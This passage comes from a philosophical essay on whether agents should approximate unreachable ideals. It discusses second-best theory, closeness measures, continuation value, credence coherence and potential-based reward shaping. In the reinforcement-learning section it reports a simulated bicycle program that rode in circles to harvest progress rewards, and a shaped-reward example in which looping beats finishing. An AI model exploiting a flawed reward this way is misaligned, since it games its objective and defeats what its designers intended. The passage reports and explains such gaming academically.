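Hammerton and Patra agree that people make this mistake but think Estlund's account is too narrow. Superset only covers conditions that someone either satisfies or doesn't, but many approximations are a matter of degree. They imagine a saver whose adviser recommends putting $1,000 into a pension that the government will match. The saver has only $900 and pays that in as the next best thing. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, the pension grows by $1,800. If it matches only payments of at least $1,000, the pension grows by $900, and the adviser thinks unmatched payments are a poor use of money. Paying in $900 may then be a mistake, but it isn't a mistake about sets of conditions.

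They also object that Estlund turns every approximation into a deductive argument with the false premise that the nearest thing is always the next best. Someone who buys the nearest thing to a favourite coat may believe only that the nearest thing is usually the next best, at least with coats.

Hammerton and Patra describe reasoning by approximation as having three stages. A person works out which properties are relevant, ranks the options by how much they resemble each other or an ideal in those properties, and uses this ranking as a guide to their value. The last stage depends on the probability α that the ranking by resemblance matches the ranking by value. If α is 1, the argument is deductively valid. If α is high but below 1, the conclusion is probable, and if α is low, the argument is weak.

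Their examples all involve ranking gold objects by weight to estimate their price:

- For plain coins and bars from a single foundry, α is 1.
- For ordinary gold jewellery, α is below 1 but still fairly high, because craftsmanship also affects the price.
- For a group that includes an 1837 sovereign and a bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died, α is very low.

The account also helps show where a well-known example from Robert Goodin goes wrong. A buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, which the dealer doesn't have. A new silver Ford shares two of its three important features, and a year-old black Mercedes shares none, but the buyer may sensibly prefer the Mercedes. Hammerton and Patra deny that the Ford is closer to the Rolls-Royce, because the Ford is less luxurious than the Mercedes. A year-old silver Jaguar that was more luxurious than the Mercedes would be a better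 approximation.

This makes approximation safer but also less useful. By their rule, one option is closer to the ideal than another only if it has at least as much of every relevant property and more of at least one. They admit the rule can't compare a society that holds elections but bans protests with one that allows protests but holds no elections. An agent with an unreachable goal often faces this kind of choice, like the architect who has a detailed goal-model of a cathedral but can afford only the nave or the tower.

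The rule for ranking options also assumes that more of each property makes an option more valuable. This assumption fails for the platform once its left winch has jammed, so the rule gives no ranking of the three heights. An agent would have to know how height and tilt interact before it could tell whether it could reason by approximation, and with that knowledge it could calculate the best height directly.

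### What counts as close

Sen said only that the mixture is closer to red wine "in an obvious descriptive sense". If we measured closeness by how enjoyable a drink is, white wine would be closer to red than the mixture is, and serving it would count as approximating the ideal. So whether approximation fails depends partly on what we mean by "approximation".

Daoust distinguishes four meanings of being closer to an ideal, which can conflict. An agent could try to match the ideal quantities as nearly as possible, achieve nearly as much value, share as many of the ideal's features as it can, or preserve as many of the relationships between quantities as it can. For example, a patient with a blood clot needs 10 millilitres of an anticoagulant. Without it he will be in great pain but survive, while 12 millilitres will kill him. A dose of 12 millilitres is closer to the ideal than no dose in quantity,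 but much further from it in value.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is about relationships. The society with too much security shows how little this may imply about quantities:

| Division of effort | f | e | s | Value | Distance from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps equality level with security | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.864 | 0.49 |
| Has the highest value | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.889 | 0.47 |
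| Is nearest to the ideal amounts | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.886 | 0.46 |

Preserving the remaining ideal relationship gives the worst result of the three, but the society that gets as close as it can to the ideal amounts does almost as well as possible.

Schwarz (2022) makes a similar point in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* and doubts that the theorem shows much about approximation in general. The theorem concerns ratios, so the best available state may still have the ideal amount of some features, as the society does with equality. It also assumes that the features compete with one another and, in Schwarz's view, that they are not separable. Schwarz takes this to suggest that they are not basic goods, meaning things valuable in themselves and not just for what they lead to.

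Schwarz then asks what happens if we measure closeness in basic goods, and assumes that each contributes separately to the total:

V = V₁(X₁) + V₂(X₂) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ)

An agent could still go wrong by choosing the available amounts closest to the ideal. If the ideal amount of X₁ is 7 and only amounts below 6 are available, the best of those might be 2. But Schwarz finds it plausible that if more of a basic good is always better, the best available state is also the closest to the ideal.

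The platform seems to support this. We could treat correct height and steadiness as its two basic goods. With its right end a metre up, the platform is as near as it can be to the correct height but far from steady, so this position is no longer obviously the closest to the ideal.

Schwarz's proposal can give the wrong result when the agent has to give up some of one good to get more of another. Suppose each unit of either good adds one unit of value, and the ideal is 10 units of each. If the agent can have either 10 and 3 or 6 and 6, the first option is better, with a total value of 13 against 12. But the second is closer to the ideal, at a straight-line distance of about 5.7 against 7.

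We could fix this by adding up the shortfalls instead, which come to 7 for the first option and 8 for the second. But the sum of the shortfalls is the value that the agent loses by missing the ideal, so the closest state is now the best by definition. The agent has to know how much value each option has before it can tell which is closest, so closeness can't help it choose.

The inference about basic goods is also doubtful. Ranking societies by f × e × s gives the same order as ranking them by log f + log e + log s, a sum with a separate term for each good. More of each good is always better, as Schwarz requires. The society with too much security should still abandon the ideal balance between equality and security, so the problem the theorem identifies can arise even when goods contribute separately to the total.

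Schwarz is right, however, that the theorem doesn't rule out every kind of approximation. If one available option has at least as much of every basic good as any other, it is both the best and the closest on any reasonable measure. The wine, the review and the platform are counterexamples only because we described them by their ingredients, steps and heights. But people usually describe their goals this way, so we can't dismiss the counterexamples as artificial.

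### Sometimes wrong, usually wrong or no guide at all

Critics of approximation could be claiming that it sometimes leads to a worse choice, that it usually does, or that closeness to the goal is no evidence of value. A single counterexample proves the first claim, and there are several. So a rational agent need not always get as close as it can to an unreachable goal, unless we define closeness as value.

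It is harder to show that approximation usually fails. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem does not show this. It implies that when goods interact, the other ideal conditions would remain exactly right only by coincidence, but an approximation that is not exactly right may still be very good. The society that keeps equality level with security loses less than 3 per cent of the value it could have had, and the platform with c at 0.1 loses almost nothing. To show that approximation usually leads to a bad choice, critics would need to know how strongly the parts of real goals interact, and they cannot learn that from the theorem.

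Economists also disagree about the practical lesson. Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that when a government can reach neither the ideal nor the second best, it should still, in quite general circumstances, meet the conditions for the ideal one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this argument. He holds that the theory of second best showed that any one policy's effect on welfare depends on its context. If so, we should expect approximating the ideal to help in some contexts and do harm in others, and we can't say which is more common without studying them.

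We would have to know nothing about the agent except its goal to conclude from the axioms that closeness is no evidence of value. If we then thought every strict ranking of the outcomes outside G equally likely, the closer of any two outcomes would rank higher in exactly half of the rankings, so we could not infer which was better from which was closer.

But we usually know more than that about an agent's preferences. If a toolmaker wants a perfectly flat plate, we can be fairly sure they would prefer a nearly flat one to a bent one. The axioms permit the opposite preference, but it is unlikely.

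In *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens explains that the theorem shows only what is "not necessarily" so, then adds that it leaves us with "no reasonable expectation" that the best available state is the one closest to the ideal. This step seems too quick. The second claim is true if we have only the theorem to go on, but someone who also knows that resemblance has been a good guide in similar cases can reasonably expect it to be one again, just as a dealer can estimate the price of a gold chain by weighing it.

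Hammerton and Patra's α represents this kind of evidence, but they don't explain how to measure it for a new goal. A jeweller can learn it from past sales. An agent that has discovered its goal is unreachable may have no comparable record, and it can't use records from goals whose parts interact differently. It would do better to find out whether the parts of its own goal interact like those in the tilting platform example.

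## When being closer to the goal is better

Defenders of approximation tend to think of cases like a half-written book, where the work done so far makes the rest easier, while critics think of cases like the ledge, where the agent has to stop partway. They could agree about most of these cases if they distinguished between the value of stopping in a state and the value of continuing from it.

### The ledge with and without a crossing

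Suppose a cable runs from the ledge to the far bank. It carries cargo across safely 99 times in 100, and otherwise drops it somewhere as bad as the ledge. Cargo that stays on the ledge is worth −5, but once cargo is there, an agent that uses the cable can expect 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.85.

The −5 is the ledge's *stopping utility*, the utility of a state if the agent ends there. The 9.85 is its *continuation value*, the best expected utility the agent can still obtain from a state by acting further. If action a costs c(a), the continuation value of state s is

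C(s) = max over a of [Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) − c(a)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to. Since the agent can choose whether to stop, the value of that state, V(s′), is the larger of its stopping utility and its continuation value.

The agent calculates these values by working backward from the far bank. If lowering the cargo to the ledge always works and takes 0.3 in effort, home has a continuation value of 9.85 − 0.3 = 9.55. If there is no cable, the agent may still be able to haul the cargo from the ledge back home, with a penalty of 2.

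| State | Stopping utility | Worth with the cable | Worth if nobody can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 9.55 | 0 |
| Ledge | −5 | 9.85 | −2, or −5 if the agent can't haul the cargo back |
| Far bank | 10 | 10 | out of reach |

With the cable in place, each successful step towards the far bank leaves the agent better off. If continuing is best, then by definition V(s) equals the average of V(s′) minus the cost of the step, so the next state is on average worth more than the present one by that cost. When no step can fail, every step along the best path therefore raises the continuation value by its cost. When a step can fail, the value rises if it succeeds and falls if it doesn't.

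The best path doesn't always shorten the distance to the goal. An agent that walks two miles upstream to a safe bridge gets no nearer to the point opposite its home, but its continuation value rises throughout the walk.

If the agent reaches the ledge and finds no cable, the ledge's value drops from 9.85 to −2. Stopping there always had a utility of −5, and any value above that came from what the agent could do next. The agent should now haul the cargo home, even though this takes it away from the goal. If it stayed because the ledge had been worth 9.85 an hour earlier, it would be treating a means as an end, like the designer in Van Roy's example who rewarded the halfway state.

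An agent can sensibly approach a goal it may not be able to reach. Suppose the agent will find out whether the cable exists only when it gets to the ledge. If it can haul the cargo back, it should go down whenever the chance of a cable is above about 19 per cent, because at that chance the expected gain, 0.194 × 9.85 + 0.806 × (−2), equals the 0.3 it loses by going down. If it can't haul the cargo back, the chance has to be above about 36 per cent.

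Some agents also care about the journey. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions to agents that make a series of choices. If an agent's past also does not affect its preferences between futures, each step contributes a reward and a multiplier that scales everything after it. A stronger condition removes the multipliers, and the utility of a journey is then the sum of its rewards.

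Their strongest condition is that the agent cares only about where a journey starts and ends. Its utility is then Φ(end) − Φ(start), where Φ is a function of states that they call a potential. If the gorge agent met this condition, Φ would be its stopping utility. Going from home to the ledge would be worth −5, going from the ledge to the far bank 15, and going down and back 0. The agent that loses 2 by hauling its cargo home doesn't meet the condition, and neither does a society that moves towards an ideal through a series of reforms, because people have to live through every stage.

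### One peak or several

When an agent cannot reach the goal, continuation value can come only from the states it can reach. Whether it should still move closer to the goal depends on how stopping utility varies among those states.

In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) draws a curve on which value reaches a low peak at A, falls through B to a valley at C, and then climbs to the ideal at D. Someone at B who can reach D should go through the valley, because C has a high continuation value despite its low stopping utility. If they can't get past C, they should go to A instead, even though it is further from the ideal.

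*On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* gives a counterexample in which the ideal amount of a good is 7 but the best available amount is 2. This counterexample also requires a valley in the curve. If the curve had only one peak, at the ideal, an available amount just below 6 would be at least as good as 2.

With several quantities, the equivalent of a single smooth peak is a dome. More exactly, suppose u is a concave function, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, and that its highest point is the ideal x*. If the agent moves from x a fraction t of the way to x*, then

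u((1 − t)x + t x*) ≥ (1 − t)u(x) + t u(x*) ≥ u(x)

A step straight towards the ideal therefore never makes things worse, however far away the ideal is and even if the agent can never reach it.

The platform with two winches has a dome-shaped utility function, yet the agent did badly by getting as close to the ideal as it could. The jammed winch stopped it from moving straight towards the ideal, and the nearest available point lay in a different direction. When the utility function is a dome, it makes sense to move straight towards the ideal, but not always to pick the nearest available point.

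Near a smooth peak, the loss from missing the ideal by a distance d is usually about k × d², where k depends on the direction of the miss. If k is the same in every direction, the nearest available point is also the best. If the largest k is r times the smallest, the loss at the nearest point is at most r times the loss at the best one.

When both ends of the platform are wrong by the same amount, k is 1 if the errors are in the same direction and 7 if they are in opposite directions. The nearest point could therefore have lost up to seven times as much as the best one. It actually lost about 2.3 times as much (4 against 1.75). For a steel plate that works equally well whichever corner is slightly high, r is close to 1, and the toolmaker can safely judge by distance.

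### Features that contribute separately

Another favourable case is one where each feature of the goal adds its own value, whatever the other features are like, and improving one doesn't limit the others. The agent can then improve each feature as far as possible without considering the rest. Daoust describes three signs that a goal is not like this:

- Features may work only in combination, as a car and its fuel do.
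- One feature may replace another, as a second car does when the first breaks down.
- Features may spoil each other. Someone may enjoy driving and enjoy drinking, but should not do both at once.

The kind of resemblance to the ideal also matters. In another of Daoust's examples, the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking for 100 people would match one feature of the ideal but waste the cake. The right choice is to bake nothing, which keeps the ideal's relationship of one piece per guest.

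Preserving the relationships found in the ideal can also be a mistake, by the theorem of the second best, but the loss may be small. Daoust gives an example in which welfare depends on apples, bananas and cherries, and the best possible score is 1.218. When an obstacle upsets the balance between apples and cherries, the best available score falls to 1.108. Someone who still kept the ideal balance between bananas and cherries would score about 1.097, only 1 per cent less.

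Daoust also applies the idea to communities of researchers, starting from an argument by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Suppose the evidence favours one theory over its rival by 51 to 49. A researcher who weighed the evidence perfectly might choose to work on the better-supported theory, but if everyone did so, nobody would develop the other. A community may therefore find more truths if some of its members are less than ideal judges of the evidence.

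In Daoust's version, a community benefits from diverse methods, from members who rely on each other's results, and from mutual criticism. These features interact, since researchers can't criticise work they haven't read, and people with different methods find better objections but have more trouble relying on each other. A community that loses one feature may need to change how much it invests in the others. The argument shows that such a problem can arise, but we can't tell how serious it is without knowing how strongly the features interact.

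### Rugged landscapes

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus applies the picture of peaks and valleys to justice. Similar societies are neighbours in this landscape, and height represents how just they are. If the ground rises smoothly to a single peak, reformers don't need an ideal, because they can reach the top by always choosing the next step up. An ideal is useful only on rugged ground, where always climbing may leave them on a minor peak. But there, a step towards the ideal may well make society less just.

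Gaus expects that a society moving toward its ideal will sometimes get worse along the way, because its institutions interact. He also argues that people know much more about societies like their own than about very different ones. A society that aims for its ideal may therefore give up an improvement it can identify for one whose size it can only guess.

This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends approximation as a general policy, but less so for an agent that knows options closer to the goal are better and can't easily judge directly which option is best. For example, a toolmaker may find it hard to judge which of two plates would work better in a machine, but easy to measure which is flatter.

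If an agent can't reach the ideal, it has even less reason to approach it across rugged ground. The height of the highest peak can't justify crossing a valley, because the agent will never get there. Crossing makes sense only if the agent can reach a place on the other side that is good enough to make up for the losses along the way.

### Beliefs that come nearer to coherence

*Coherence* is an unreachable ideal that philosophers have studied in enough detail to calculate what approaching it achieves. It requires a person's degrees of belief, or credences, to obey the laws of probability. For example, credences in heads and tails should add up to 1. Nobody has fully coherent credences about everything, because working out how all their beliefs are related would take unlimited computing power.

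Incoherent credences expose a person to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. He considers 20 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and for one that pays $1 on tails. If he sells both bets to a bookmaker, he collects 40 cents but has to pay out $1 however the coin lands, so he loses 60 cents.

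De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, measure a person's incoherence by the distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Of the several possible distances, they prefer the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes needed in each credence. For credences that don't depend on any supposition, this distance equals the largest sure loss a bookmaker can impose when no bet has a stake above $1. Joshua's credences add up to 0.4 and should add up to 1, so his distance is 0.6, which matches the loss of 60 cents.

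Joshua can reduce this loss without becoming fully coherent. Accuracy can improve along the way too. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. If Joshua raises both credences equally, the results are the same whichever way the coin lands:

| Credence in each side | Sure loss | Brier score |
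|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 | $0.30 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 | $0 | 0.50 |

As Konek recounts in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Staffel argues that incoherent people can always change their credences in a way that makes them more accurate whatever the truth is and also reduces their sure loss. People can therefore get some of the benefit of coherence without ever reaching it, unlike a gambler who needs $10,000 for an operation. In the terms used for the gorge, each step improves the stopping utility.

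The result still allows a more coherent person to have less accurate beliefs than a less coherent one. Suppose one forecaster has credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.3 in tails, and another has 0.1 and 0.85. The second is closer to coherence, with a distance of 0.05 against 0.2. But if the coin lands heads, the first has a Brier score of 0.10 and the second has 1.53, where lower is better. Babic objects that comparing the rationality of incoherent people in this way depends too much on luck.

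### Which way to approach

Many different sets of credences are coherent, so a person also has to choose which of them to approach. In an example Konek takes from earlier work, Joshua knows that the coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, so the best coherent credences for him are 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. But the coherent credences nearest to his own, by straight-line distance, are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving towards those would replace his one correct credence with a worse one.

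Suppose he must choose between a bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a riskier one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the true chances, the first has an expected value of 3.8 and the second 4.6. If he decides by his credence in heads, he will choose the second now but switch to the first once that credence rises above 1/3.

If Joshua moves halfway towards 0.5 and 0.5, his average Brier score, calculated from the true chances, will be 0.545. If he moves halfway towards 0.2 and 0.8, it will be 0.41. Both moves reduce his sure loss by the same amount, so Konek concludes that a smaller sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. By Manhattan distance, which De Bona and Staffel prefer, the two coherent destinations are equally close, so that measure doesn't help Joshua choose the better one either.

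Konek keeps the general strategy but replaces sure loss with a measure of how far a person's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over many decisions between two options. At least for credences in a statement and its negation, some move towards coherence is then certain to improve both accuracy and guidance, if the two are measured in similar enough ways. But for some standard pairs of measures, a person with credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation has no single move that is certain to improve both.

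### Copying the ideal's rules

Even when moving closer to coherence helps, following one of the rules that a coherent person follows may not. De Bona and Staffel's paper concerns how people with incoherent credences should plan to update them. Suppose, to adapt one of its examples, that an agent has these credences about a bridge:

- 0.4 that it is standing and wide enough for a cart.
- 0.4 that it is standing and too narrow.
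- 0.9 that it is standing.
- 0.2 that it is not standing.

The usual rule divides the first credence by the third. Under this rule, if the agent learns that the bridge is standing, its credence that the bridge is wide enough should become 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. But in the nearest coherent set of credences, by Manhattan distance, the bridge is standing with probability 0.8, which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Planning to adopt 0.5 leaves the agent's largest sure loss at 10 cents, while planning to adopt 0.44 raises it to about 14 cents. De Bona and Staffel recommend planning in a way that adds nothing to the sure loss. For a coherent agent, this is the same as the usual rule.

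Daoust offers a more abstract counterexample. Anna has credences a in statement A, b in statement B and c in the negation of B. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both being true is 0.5. She should therefore minimise

F = (ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²

She can hold only credences that satisfy ab + bc + ca = 1. She can still reach the ideal, where F is 0, with credences of about 0.77, 0.65 and 0.35. Two ratios describe this point. Daoust then adds an obstacle that prevents her from satisfying one of them. Her best remaining credences are 0.89, 0.70 and 0.24, where F is about 0.02, and they violate the other ratio too.

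The example is weaker than it looks. No credences between 0 and 1 satisfy the other ratio together with the limit and the obstacle, so Anna could not have kept that ratio. F measures how far she is from meeting the requirements, so by that measure her best credences are the closest available to the ideal. If the example succeeded, it would count against preserving the ideal's ratios but support getting as close to the ideal as possible.

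### Rewards for progress

Computer scientists encountered the difference between stopping utility and continuation value in practice when they began rewarding programs for progress. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If the only reward comes at a distant goal, the program may run for a very long time before it receives any. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

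Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

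Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle starts at the first of four points in a row, with the goal after the last. Each step between points earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer then adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it can earn more by going back and forth long enough than by finishing.

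The designer can fix this by taking back the added reward when the program retreats. Suppose the four points have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the added reward for each step is the change in potential. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer intervened.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The added reward for moving from s to s′ must have the form

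F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any function of states, and γ is the discount factor, which is at most 1 and sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. A plan that is best with the added rewards is also best without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, could make a bad plan look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

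When γ is 1, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over a whole journey everything cancels except Φ(end) − Φ(start). In the theorem, stopping counts as a move to a single final state, so Φ(end) is the same wherever the program stops. The added rewards therefore have the same total for every plan and can't change which plan is best.

In the gorge example, suppose a designer gives home a potential of 0, the ledge 5, the far bank 10 and the final state 0. The agent gains 5 when it lowers its cargo to the ledge, but loses 5 if it stops there. Under the theorem, an agent can get a reward for progress while it travels, but it can't keep the reward for ending up closer. If the designer let it keep the 5, the ledge would be as good as home, and any larger bonus would make the agent prefer to leave its cargo on the ledge.

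The theorem allows any potential, but some are more helpful than others. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is each state's continuation value, the most reward the program can still expect from that state. The best step from any state then has an average reward of zero and every worse step has a negative one, so the program can recognise a good step without looking ahead. Nobody knows these values in advance, so designers estimate them. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, a program had to cross a grid and received a reward of -1 for each step. Its moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, which is a rough estimate of the reward still to come.

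Distance is a good potential there because the grid has no obstacles. In the gorge with a sound bridge two miles upstream, a potential based on distance would penalise some of the steps on the best route. The theorem guarantees that the agent's best plan would still use the bridge, although the agent might take longer to learn it.

### Later findings on progress rewards

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding these rewards affects learning in the same way as giving the program Φ as its first estimate of each state's value. A progress reward of the kind the theorem allows is therefore best understood as a guess about continuation value, which the program corrects with experience.

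According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published the basic result in 1975, more than two decades before Ng and colleagues rediscovered it. The notes call Ng and colleagues' converse partial because it relies on an assumption about how the program can move between states.

The guarantee has affected practice less than one might expect. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robots learned from simpler progress rewards without this guarantee. In the paper's tests on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, rewards based on potentials sped up learning only slightly. But they still worked when the researchers changed their size, which made them easier to tune.

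In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, which an agent needs if it corrects its map. Suppose the gorge agent uses its continuation values as potentials, and lowering the cargo raises the potential by 0.3, from 9.55 to 9.85. If the agent then discovers that there is no cable, the ledge's potential should fall to −2. The agent's next added reward is the next state's potential on the corrected map minus the 9.85 already counted. Hauling the cargo home, where the potential is now 0, therefore adds −9.85. The agent loses all the credit it had received for a crossing it can't make, but this gives it no reason to stay on the ledge, because it would lose the same amount by stopping there.
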